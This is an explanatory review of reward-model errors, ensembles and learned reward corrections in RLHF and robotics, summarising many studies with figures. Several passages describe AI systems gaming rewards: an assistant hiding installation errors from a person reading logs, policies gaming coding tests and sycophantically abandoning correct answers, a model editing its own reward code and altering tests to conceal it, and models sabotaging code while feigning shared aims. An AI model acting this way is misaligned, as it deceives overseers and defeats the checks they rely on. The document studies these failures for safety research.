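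The weak language model limits what these results can show. Only about 3% of its attempts were correct, so one or two problems could change how the rules rank. Perfect selection would have solved 44 of the 120 problems, but every rule missed most of the correct solutions available.

Afrin and Shihab also tried to calculate a certificate, a guaranteed upper limit on the quality lost through the ensemble's errors. The error variance they measured was typically 0.017, but the margin they had to add for measuring it on only 80 problems was 0.61. All 855 certificates equalled the largest possible loss, so none ruled out any loss. They estimate that a useful certificate would need about 100,000 pairs of solutions.

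An earlier test in the same paper measured quality with a separate reward model based on Llama. By that measure, an ensemble of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent members, which implies an average correlation between members' errors of a little over 0.5. Compared with a single reward model, the ensemble reduced overstatement by 33% with one language model and 46% with another, but it reduced the quality lost by not selecting the best response by only 10% and 16%. These figures are rough because the test included only one ensemble of four, and random errors in the Llama-based model would make the correlation look higher than it is.

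### How much do language models' errors overlap?

Reward models usually start from pretrained language models, so shared errors among language models are a reason to expect shared errors among reward models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

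On the first leaderboard, coming from the same company raised models' agreement on wrong answers by only about two percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect, and more accurate models shared more errors even across companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. If an ensemble is built from better pretrained models, its members may therefore make fewer errors but share more of them.

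Goel and colleagues also found that language models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for differences in accuracy. One judge, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

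Models may also choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests this to explain why models that got a question wrong in its test chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which model to trust.

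Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much language-model judges share errors. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences related to each other, for example whether one contradicted the other. Kohli took the majority label from a hundred people as the correct answer for each pair. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise that figure above about 2.6. The nine were worth 1.99 independent judges on a thousand pairs of responses from RewardBench, which tests preference judgements and so is closer to the work of a reward model.

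When all nine judges agreed about a pair of sentences, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would all have been wrong on about 0.02% of such pairs. Ambiguous sentences explain only a little of the correlation between the judges' errors, which fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs on which people disagreed to a similar degree.

More complicated ways of combining the votes helped little. The best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected of independent judges. On RewardBench, the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time and the panel 92.7%, though identifying the best judge requires knowing the correct answers.

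Choosing judges from different families also helped less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors all came from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

Gorbett and colleagues give a formula that explains why a lower correlation may bring little benefit. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a false claim with probability

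p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, so that ρ falls to 0.26, lowers the share that both accept to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 25% of false claims, that share is 9.5%, which removes most of the improvement.

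The measured effect was similarly small. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read the judgements of 15 models from their activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and the rate of shared false acceptance from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the rate of shared false acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. An ensemble gains most when its members differ without becoming less accurate, as the differently pretrained reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues did.

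### Choosing questions by disagreement

Disagreement can also guide the collection of feedback. A human label should improve the reward models more if they disagree about the comparison than if they agree. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested this on human comparisons of summaries. The reward models all started from the same pretrained language model with 417 million parameters. Each started with a different random final layer and was trained on a different random half of the chosen comparisons.

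The program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label for the one the members disagreed on most, until it had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Two other ways of choosing uncertain or promising comparisons did no better.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a model whose probabilities they knew, which let them measure the ensemble's error on each comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, so even in the larger ensemble disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. They suspect that the members were too similar because they started from the same pretrained model. Christiano and colleagues, whose reward models did not start from a shared language model,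 had found that choosing comparisons by disagreement helped in about three quarters of their robotics and video-game tasks. The task may also have mattered, since random choice is hard to beat if most comparisons of summaries are about equally informative.

In a small trial, Afrin and Shihab trained one language model on preferences for the prompts where reward models disagreed most, and another on preferences for randomly chosen prompts. A separate reward model scored the first model slightly higher in all three pairs of training runs. The average difference was 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so it remains unclear whether choosing prompts by disagreement helps.

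Even where disagreement works as a way to choose which responses to ask a person about, it is unlikely to select a response that every member overrates equally. A random sample would include some of these responses.

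## What happens when the learned correction is itself wrong?

The errors that ensemble members share often come from the feedback they all trained on, and a corrective term can pick up the same errors. People's choices may fit several explanations of what they want, the people may not have seen everything that happened, or the learning program may assume a false model of how they choose. Most research on these problems deals with rewards learned from scratch, but they can also affect a corrective term because it learns from the same kind of comparisons, usually with the same Bradley-Terry formula.

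### Features that merely accompany good behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for three simulated robots. One moved the tip of its arm to a target, one fed a patient with a spoon, and one scratched an itch on a patient's arm. The researchers produced behaviour of varying quality by replacing different shares of a well-trained policy's actions with random ones. For each task, a program labelled 52,326 comparisons using the true reward.

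| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor optimisation of the learned reward does not explain why the policies failed. On the reaching task, the failed policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward, while the successful one scored 3.4.

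In the feeding task, nearly every recorded trajectory approached the mouth from the front. Suppose the spoon's position is measured in centimetres, with 0 at the mouth, positive numbers in front of it and negative numbers behind it. In front of the mouth, "a lower number is better" and "a shorter distance is better" rank every position the same way, so the comparisons could not distinguish the two rules. The reward model learned the first rule, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

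The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the training data, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. None of the recorded arms moved very fast, but a spinning arm could move much faster and collect more reward than it would by reaching the target. Tien and colleagues call this mistake *causal confusion*, meaning that the model rewards a feature that accompanies good behaviour instead of what makes the behaviour good.

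Hiding the joint angles and speeds from the reward model greatly improved the reaching robot's performance. The same change did not help with feeding, where the model had misused the spoon's position, a feature it needed. For scratching, neither more data nor a larger reward model helped. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch. They also tried penalising the policy for departing from the behaviour in the training data, but the penalty relied on another learned network, which the policy also exploited.

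A corrective term could make the same mistake on the highway. If the cars that block the ramp in the comparisons all happen to be in the right-hand lane, g may learn to penalise driving in that lane instead of blocking the ramp.

### Behaviour the evaluator cannot see

In another feeding test, the reward model received no information about the food, although the labels were based on it. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study the opposite case, in which the agent sees everything but the person giving feedback does not.

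Their example is an AI assistant that installs software while a person reads the log. The assistant can run the installation with a command that hides error messages. If the installation succeeds, a success message appears in the log. If it fails and the error is hidden, the log is empty, just as it would be if the assistant had skipped the installation.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and skipping the installation 0, and half of all attempts succeed. An honest attempt is then worth 1 on average, and an attempt with errors hidden is worth 0.5. A hidden failure and a skipped installation both leave an empty log. If the person thinks an empty log means a hidden failure only 20% of the time, they value it at 0.2 × (−5) = −1, so hiding errors seems to be worth (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5. A reward learned from this person's choices teaches the assistant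 to hide errors. Honest attempts would look better only if the person thought an empty log meant a hidden failure more than 80% of the time.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The policy looks better than the optimal policy because people overestimate it more. They also describe *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up true reward to avoid being underestimated. For example, if a successful installation leaves no message and the person assumes silence means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to print long logs that the person would rather not read.

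They proved that one or the other must occur whenever partial information leads training to a worse policy, provided that each situation always looks the same to the evaluator. The reason is that

apparent return = true return + average overestimate − average underestimate.

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return than the truly best policy but a lower true return, so its average overestimate must be larger, or its average underestimate smaller.

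More comparisons would not help, because the person would judge the same logs in the same way. One remedy is to model what the evaluator believes on seeing each log. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators in four versions of the installation task. Ordinary reward learning never found the best policy, while learning that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three versions, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not errors would have been hidden, so the learner cannot infer from the feedback how much the person minds the hiding. The method also requires knowing the evaluator's beliefs, which is much harder with real people.

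### A false model of how people choose

Even evaluators who see everything may not choose the way the learning program assumes. The usual formula for comparing clips assumes that people prefer the one with the higher total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people also consider where a clip starts and ends, and propose that they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose actions are closer to the best available.

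In their example, one clip shows a car driving fast towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. Another shows a car that narrowly avoids a crash and only scrapes the wall. Suppose the scrape has a reward of −10, the coming crash has a reward of −100, and nothing else affects the reward. The usual formula compares the total reward within each clip, 0 and −10, so it predicts that people will almost always choose the first. But the first driver's regret is 100, because the crash could have been avoided, and the second driver's is 0, because that driver did as well as possible from a bad start. If people choose the second clip, a program that uses the usual formula can fit their choice only by rating the scrape above the drive towards the wall.

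To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game in which each event had a stated value in dollars, then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to giving the actual choices a probability of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret therefore fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Assuming regret led to a nearly optimal policy more often than assuming total reward when there were few preferences, but both assumptions led to one when there were many.

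The total-reward model has another weakness in tasks that can end early, because comparing clips of equal length cannot detect a constant added to the reward at every step. If the true reward is −1 for each step towards a goal but the learned reward is 2 higher, the agent receives +1 per step and maximises its learned reward by never reaching the goal. A corrective term can also contain such a shift, although PBRR's penalty on unnecessary corrections would discourage it.

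*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why the usual method works as often as it does, even if people choose by regret. In that case, the program learns how far each action falls short of the best one and treats that shortfall as a reward. The best action in every state earns 0, as in potential-based shaping with a perfect potential, so the best policy stays the same.

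Even a small error in the learned reward can make an agent circle forever. This happens if each step around a loop earns 0.01 instead of 0 and the agent does not discount later rewards. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the task, even if carrying on would be better. In 1,080 runs on small gridworlds, Knox and colleagues compared this agent with one that simply chose the action with the highest learned value. Their performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent would do better. Including clips that continue after the task ends, with no further reward, reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

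Another option is to change how people give feedback so that it fits the preference model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried showing people each clip's total reward or regret, training them to follow one of the models, and rewording the question. The first method worked but requires the true reward. Training also worked, but a follow-up found no effect when people applied it to a new task, perhaps because they were tired. Rewording the question helped for only some of the models. None of these methods addresses feedback that changes as the agent improves, as it did with the virtual dog.

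### Why a low test error does not settle the matter

Researchers often check a learned reward by measuring its error on feedback kept out of training. Tien and colleagues' robot experiments show that this check can fail, and a small calculation shows why.

Suppose that one state makes up 0.1% of the data, the learned reward overstates its value by 10, and every other state's reward is exactly right. The average error is

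0.001 × 10 = 0.01.

Now suppose the state is truly worth 0 per step and the best alternative is worth 5. The learned reward values the state at 10, so the agent goes there and stays. The learned reward's error is now 10 per step, a thousand times the test error of 0.01, and the agent loses 5 per step compared with the best policy. Doubling the test data would make the estimate of the test error more precise but would not make the problem any easier to see.

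A low enough test error gives some protection. If a state makes up a share d of the data, its error can be at most the average error divided by d. To guarantee an error below 0.1 in a state with a share of 0.1%, the average error would have to be below 0.0001. Even a test error of zero would not limit the error in a state that never appears in the data. A language model can write so many different responses that nearly all of them are missing from the data.

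Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study the gap between error and regret in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, subtitled "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". For best-of-n, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives an upper bound on regret that grows with the reward model's largest error instead of its average error. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore judges a learned reward by the true reward of the policy it produces.

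Researchers can also update the error measure as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes retraining the reward model during policy training, giving more weight to responses that the current policy has become more likely to write. This improved results on summaries and chatbot responses. However, the method cannot give more weight to examples of a fault if the data contain none.

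A more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy. Tien and colleagues found that, when labels were noisy, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data.

### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

Test accuracy also counts errors that hardly matter. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones according to how they affect policy-gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. In their simplified setting, each response has an adjustable score that determines its probability. Training changes that score at a rate of

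probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

Training makes a response less likely when its reward is below average. If a bad response should get −1 but gets −0.5, and the average is 0, the error is benign because training still makes the response less likely. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes is also benign, because the error's effect on training is scaled by the response's probability.

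This second result holds only for a limited amount of training, so it need not conflict with the rare state above. For the overstatement to stay harmless, the response's probability must be exponentially smaller the longer training runs, and it must also be smaller when the overstatement is large. Best-of-n with a large n could find the response without any training.

Some errors help because they keep training away from mediocre responses. In an example from Shang and colleagues, the best response earns 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. Suppose the policy starts by giving the best response a probability of 1% and the mediocre one 30%. The average reward is −0.44. The best response's score then rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, while the mediocre one's rises at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37, about 26 times as fast. The policy soon gives the mediocre response most of the probability,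 and the best one becomes even rarer. By then the average reward is close to 0.8, and training makes little progress because the best response almost never appears and earns only about 0.2 more than average.

Now suppose that the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. The average falls to −0.98, and only the best response is above it, so training moves straight towards that response. The wrong reward has the same best response as the true one, but training with it gets there sooner. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough. Their proof assumes a single prompt and responses with nothing in common. If the mediocre response resembles the best one, learning it can help the model learn the best one.

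The same mechanism makes another kind of error harmful. A bad response that receives a middling reward can slow training, even if its reward is too low for the trained model to end up favouring it.

The researchers tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the stricter reward taught both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some other cases, partial credit succeeded where the stricter reward failed, so the difference in starting difficulty isn't the only factor.

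They also used the classification to evaluate reward models. Their adjusted accuracy ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse responses still score below the policy's average. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model as the gold standard. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The spread of the scores may be part of the explanation. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a more accurate reward model that gives the policy's initial responses nearly equal scores can raise the true reward much more slowly than a less accurate one.

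### Undeserved bonuses and undeserved penalties

A corrective term g can err by giving behaviour too much reward or too little. Suppose an agent chooses among three options whose true values are 8, 5 and −20. If g overrates the worst option by 30, that option scores 10 and the agent chooses it, which is 28 worse than the best choice. If g underrates the best option by 30, that option scores −22 and the agent chooses the one worth 5, which is only 3 worse. The mistaken bonus does more damage because it can lead the agent to the worst option available, while the mistaken penalty only moves it to the next-best one.

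An undeserved bonus is also easier to discover than an undeserved penalty. The agent keeps choosing the bad option, so it appears in the next round of feedback, where a person would reject it in favour of either alternative. An undeserved penalty makes the agent avoid the best option, so no new comparison includes that option and there is no new evidence to correct g. If people correct the bonus after ten episodes, the total loss is 280, compared with 3,000 if the penalty lasts for a thousand episodes.

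This comparison assumes that feedback continues and that people can recognise the fault. If the bonus rewards errors that the logs don't show, more feedback based on those logs will confirm the bonus. If a penalty falls on every good option, the best remaining option may be very bad.

Several of the methods described earlier tend to correct rewards by lowering them. PBRR does this for rejected behaviour, and conservative ensemble rules do it for responses on which the members disagree. Shang and colleagues' analysis offers some support for this choice, since a reward that is too low is usually benign unless it is assigned to the best response. People can detect that error only if they occasionally see behaviour that the current policy avoids, which PBRR shows them by running a reference policy.

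### Learning how far to trust a shaping term

Instead of adding a shaping term at full strength, a program could learn how much weight to give it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, call their method BiPaRS (bi-level optimisation of parameterised reward shaping). It trains the policy on

true reward + z(s, a) · f(s, a),

where f is a given shaping term and z is a weight that a neural network chooses for each state and action. A weight of 0 ignores the shaping term, and a negative weight reverses it.

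The method alternates between two steps. First, the policy trains on the combined reward with the weights fixed. Then the program measures the true reward the new policy earns and adjusts the weights to increase it. The second step is difficult because the weights affect the true reward only through the policy, so the program has to estimate how a small change in a weight would have changed what the policy learned. Hu and colleagues tried three ways of estimating this. The first gives the policy the weights as an extra input, the second traces the weights' effect through the latest policy update, and the third also includes their effect through earlier updates.

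They tested the method on a cart that has to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The true reward was −1 when the pole fell and 0 otherwise. With a helpful shaping term, which added 0.1 to the reward for pushing in the right direction, the weights stayed positive, and in one version of the task they rose from 1 to as much as 1.8.

The researchers then used a harmful term that penalised the agent by 0.1 whenever it reduced the pole's tilt. Agents trained with this term simply added to the reward performed poorly throughout. BiPaRS learned negative weights for the term, which turned the penalty into a bonus. In the version of the task where the agent could vary the force of its push, two of the three BiPaRS variants kept the pole up for about 180 steps and the third for about 130. New policies trained with the finished weights learned faster and performed better in the end than policies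 trained without shaping.

When the shaping term was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, the agent learned faster with a single weight for all states than with BiPaRS. When the term was helpful with the pole leaning right and harmful with it leaning left, BiPaRS did best. The second case is more like a learned correction, which may be right about some behaviour and wrong about the rest.

BiPaRS can correct a bad shaping term because it has a reliable reward to check the results against. The cart's reward is rarely informative, but it is never wrong. In reward repair, the available reward is itself faulty. Suppose that g correctly penalises cars on the highway for blocking the ramp, but BiPaRS uses mean velocity as the true reward. The correction would make cars merge and lower mean velocity, so the better it worked, the more harmful it would appear. BiPaRS would then reduce the weight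 on g or even make it negative, as it did with the harmful term for the cart.

Using a learned reward model for the second step would not solve this, because the weights would adapt to that model's errors. People could instead watch policies trained with a few different weights and choose the one that behaves best. Their judgement could replace the true reward that ITERS used to choose λ, at least where people can see and judge the whole result. Setting a separate weight for every state and action would need far more judgements, because each adjustment requires evaluating a new policy.

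## Do learned corrections hold beyond the feedback they were trained on?

Suppose people have marked recordings in which cars stop on a highway ramp, and a corrective term g penalises stopping there. The correction could still fail in four ways. Cars may stop on a ramp that none of the recordings showed. A new network that starts out driving at random may learn different behaviour from g than the network people watched. The original network may learn to exploit a flaw in g if it trains ten times as long. It may also stop blocking ramps but raise mean velocity through another exploit that nobody has marked. Researchers have tested learned rewards and corrections for each of these failures, with different results.

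### New instances of a marked fault

In tests by Gajcin and colleagues, ITERS learned to recognise faults in new behaviour after feedback had marked examples of them, though some faults needed far more marks than others. The feedback was simulated and always named the right feature, which made this easier than it would be with real users.

A correction can also overshoot on new cases. Huang and colleagues' method estimates how a reward model's scores change with response length and subtracts the trend. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models. On general chat prompts, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. This figure pools responses to many prompts, but best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt, so the drop doesn't show that the bias is gone from those comparisons.

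A correction can remove the overall correlation between score and length while the reward model still prefers shorter responses to the same prompt. Suppose that, after the correction, a 100-word and a 200-word response to one prompt score 1 and 0, and a 300-word and a 400-word response to another score 1.5 and 0.5. The correlation across all four responses is zero, but the shorter response to each prompt scores one point higher. Lamparth and colleagues found such a preference for shorter responses in the four newer reward models after correction. In three of them, scores depended on length more strongly within prompts than before. On school mathematics problems, all five corrected models favoured longer solutions instead. After the correction, best-of-n selected worse chat responses with two of the reward models and better ones with two others.

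Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, had more success with a classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations. They call it the Auditor. It learns from responses that people preferred and from responses written by a second policy, which they trained to find exploits. The Auditor's output A is the estimated probability that a response is genuinely good, and the policy then trains on

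corrected reward = reward-model score · A^γ,

where γ sets how severe the correction is.

On 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses with similarly high scores, the Auditor's output A averaged 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploits. With γ = 2, a response with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its score, and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. The formula penalises exploits only if their scores are positive. If an exploit scored −2, multiplying by 0.04 would raise its reward to −0.08, so the effect again depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point.

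One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this rate from 34.1% to 67.6% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The rate was 49.8% with a reward-model ensemble and 36.4% with an Auditor trained on the same fault. On coding tasks, the model gamed the tests 3.8% of the time before reinforcement learning, 56.9% after training without the Auditor, and 18.4% after training with it, so the Auditor recognised most new instances but far from all.

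### A new agent trained on the finished reward

A learned reward that works for the agent trained alongside it may fail to train a new agent. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) by freezing learned rewards and training new agents on them from scratch.

Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. Its true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. A program made 2,000 comparisons for each learned reward, spread over 50 rounds. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed but varied how much the first agent practised between rounds, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each amount of practice, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each.

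When the first agent trained for longer, it performed better, but new agents trained on the resulting reward performed worse. With 8 million steps, the first agent soon ran well, so most comparisons were between good clips, whereas with 1 million steps the clips covered bad, mediocre and good running more evenly. A new agent begins by flailing and has to learn which clumsy movements are steps towards running, and comparisons between two fast runs contain little information about that. McKinney and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it by adding comparisons of poor behaviour. The first agent could do without such guidance late in training, probably because earlier versions of the reward had already taught it to run.

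A second experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with two rooms joined by a narrow gap. The agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. In 20 runs, the first agents mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside room. A single reward network sometimes gave squares in the outside room a high reward for no reason. A new policy, calculated to be near-optimal for the frozen reward, could then head for those squares and earn almost no true reward. In other runs, the new policy did much better than the first agent.

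Averaging five reward networks diluted these stray rewards and removed the failures. Every new policy did at least as well as the agent before it. The first agents performed about equally well with one network or five, so measuring only their performance would have missed this benefit.

The effect of extra training depends on the task. In a smaller gridworld, McKinney and colleagues found that it did not harm new agents, although one measure of the distance between the learned and true rewards got worse. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues had already found reward hacking in more complex tasks in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). McKinney and colleagues cite that paper's test with frozen rewards as an earlier case of the same kind of failure.

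Changing the environment as well makes the test harder. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward network trained on the exact true rewards for an expert's steps, so faulty human judgements could not mislead it. Its output still differed greatly from the true reward. Policies trained on the learned and true rewards earned almost the same return in the original gridworld and in a version with a second goal. But if the environment contained an object that destroyed the goal, an agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object and earn nothing.

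The repaired rewards of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are more encouraging because they worked for new policies in three environments. They include the designer's original reward, which can still guide an agent where g has no training data. Their comparisons also include a reference policy's behaviour in every round, so they don't come only from a steadily improving agent. Either difference could explain this result, but nobody has tested them separately.

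### Longer or stronger optimisation

In a 2017 Pong experiment by Christiano and colleagues, a reward model trained only on early comparisons sometimes led the agent to play endless volleys. A program labelled the 5,500 comparisons using the game's true score, so human error cannot explain the failure.

The full system collected comparisons throughout training, but the number per step roughly halved each time the length of training doubled. This schedule provided many comparisons early, to train a good initial reward model, and left some for behaviour that the agent learned later.

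Freezing a reward doesn't always cause such a failure. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained policies for longer on their repaired rewards, performance eventually declined in only one of three environments.

Wolf and colleagues measured how much each new round of feedback helps a language model. Their policy had 410 million parameters and trained for 6,000 steps per round with a very weak KL penalty. After the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, the score stayed positive at that divergence, however the researchers combined the comparisons. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

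The extra rounds also produced more data, but this does not explain all of the improvement. Training the reward model on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, as many as in the first round, also avoided the collapse, so comparing the policy's current responses helped even without a larger dataset. Training on all the comparisons so far worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. A sample of the same size drawn from every round did only slightly better than the newest comparisons, so the advantage of the full dataset probably came mainly from having more data.

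In these versions, the policy restarted from the original model in every round. Continuing from the previous round's policy was much less reliable. If that policy had already overoptimised, it did not recover even with a better reward model, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Its responses had become too uniform for training to find better ones. Starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the latest policy worked better, but still less well than a full restart. Someone who repairs a reward may therefore need to retrain the policy from the original model.

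With more feedback, the policy could move further from its starting point before the reward stopped being useful, but there was still a limit. Even in the fourth round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores grew further apart as the policy moved far from that point.

Adversarial training also updates the reward model, but without new human judgements. Bukharin and colleagues assume that the responses their search finds are worse than ordinary ones. Four people checked this by comparing samples of the search results for three large public reward models. They agreed that the response found by the search was worse in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model.

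After two rounds of retraining, the same search no longer found successful exploits, and a third round helped little. About 1,000 exploits per round worked best. Adding more made the trained policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. The main gain was that policies could train longer before getting worse. Their best score in the gold-model tests rose only slightly.

These results cover only exploits that the search can find, and it cannot find responses that both reward models overrate. Exploits that worked on one large reward model worked on the others only occasionally or never, so developers would have to repeat the search for each new reward model.

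### Exploits that nobody has marked

Removing one exploit can lead a policy to another. In an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty made a model more confident and less accurate, and its stated confidence became a less reliable guide to whether it was right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a test with only those questions would have missed the harm.

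Lamparth and colleagues proved that no test on a fixed set of responses can rule out this kind of replacement, even if the test includes the true reward of every response. They constructed four cases with the same test data, reward model and correction, but different starting policies. After training, the correction improved the policy in one case. In another, it improved the policy but strengthened another bias. In the third, it strengthened another bias without improving the policy, and in the fourth it made the policy worse. The test results are the same in all four cases because the data do not include the responses that the trained policies write.

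They recommend selecting responses with the corrected reward, or briefly training a policy on it, and then measuring several features besides the one the correction targets, including at least length, expressed confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with all the evidence needed to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature. The recommended check can still miss a habit that no one thought to measure, such as the lists that became common when policies were trained on ensembles.

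Some corrections carry over to related faults. Beigi and colleagues trained an Auditor on one kind of exploit, then used it when training policies that could learn a different kind. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Auditor trained on | Correct answers abandoned | Response length (tokens) | Coding tests gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
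| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

An Auditor trained on sycophancy protected against excessive length almost as well as one trained on length itself, and the reverse was nearly as true. Protection transferred much less between either of these exploits and code gaming. Even that weaker protection may not come from detecting the new exploit, because an Auditor that lowers rewards in general also limits how far the policy moves. In the paper's main tests, an ordinary KL penalty without an Auditor brought the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to a 57.6% rate of abandoned answers, a length of 271 tokens and a 47.9% rate of gamed tests. The Auditors achieved results close to these on exploits unlike those they had trained on.

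Exploits can spread between tasks. When Beigi and colleagues rewarded a policy for exploits in coding only, its rate of abandoning correct answers rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Feedback collected on coding tasks would contain no examples of this behaviour.

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, had earlier tested whether correcting mild gaming prevents more serious gaming. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, from agreeing with a user's politics to marking unfinished items on a checklist as done. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of these it also altered tests in a way that hid the change. A model that had not been trained on the series never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. Training the model not to game the early tasks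 made it edit its reward less often, but did not stop it completely. The original rate was only about 0.14%, so these results are better evidence of whether such behaviour can survive a correction than of how common it would be.

In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study with a setup closer to ordinary training. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a language model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks from the company's own training where such cheating was possible. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that the tasks did not reward, such as sabotaging code and pretending to share its developers' aims.

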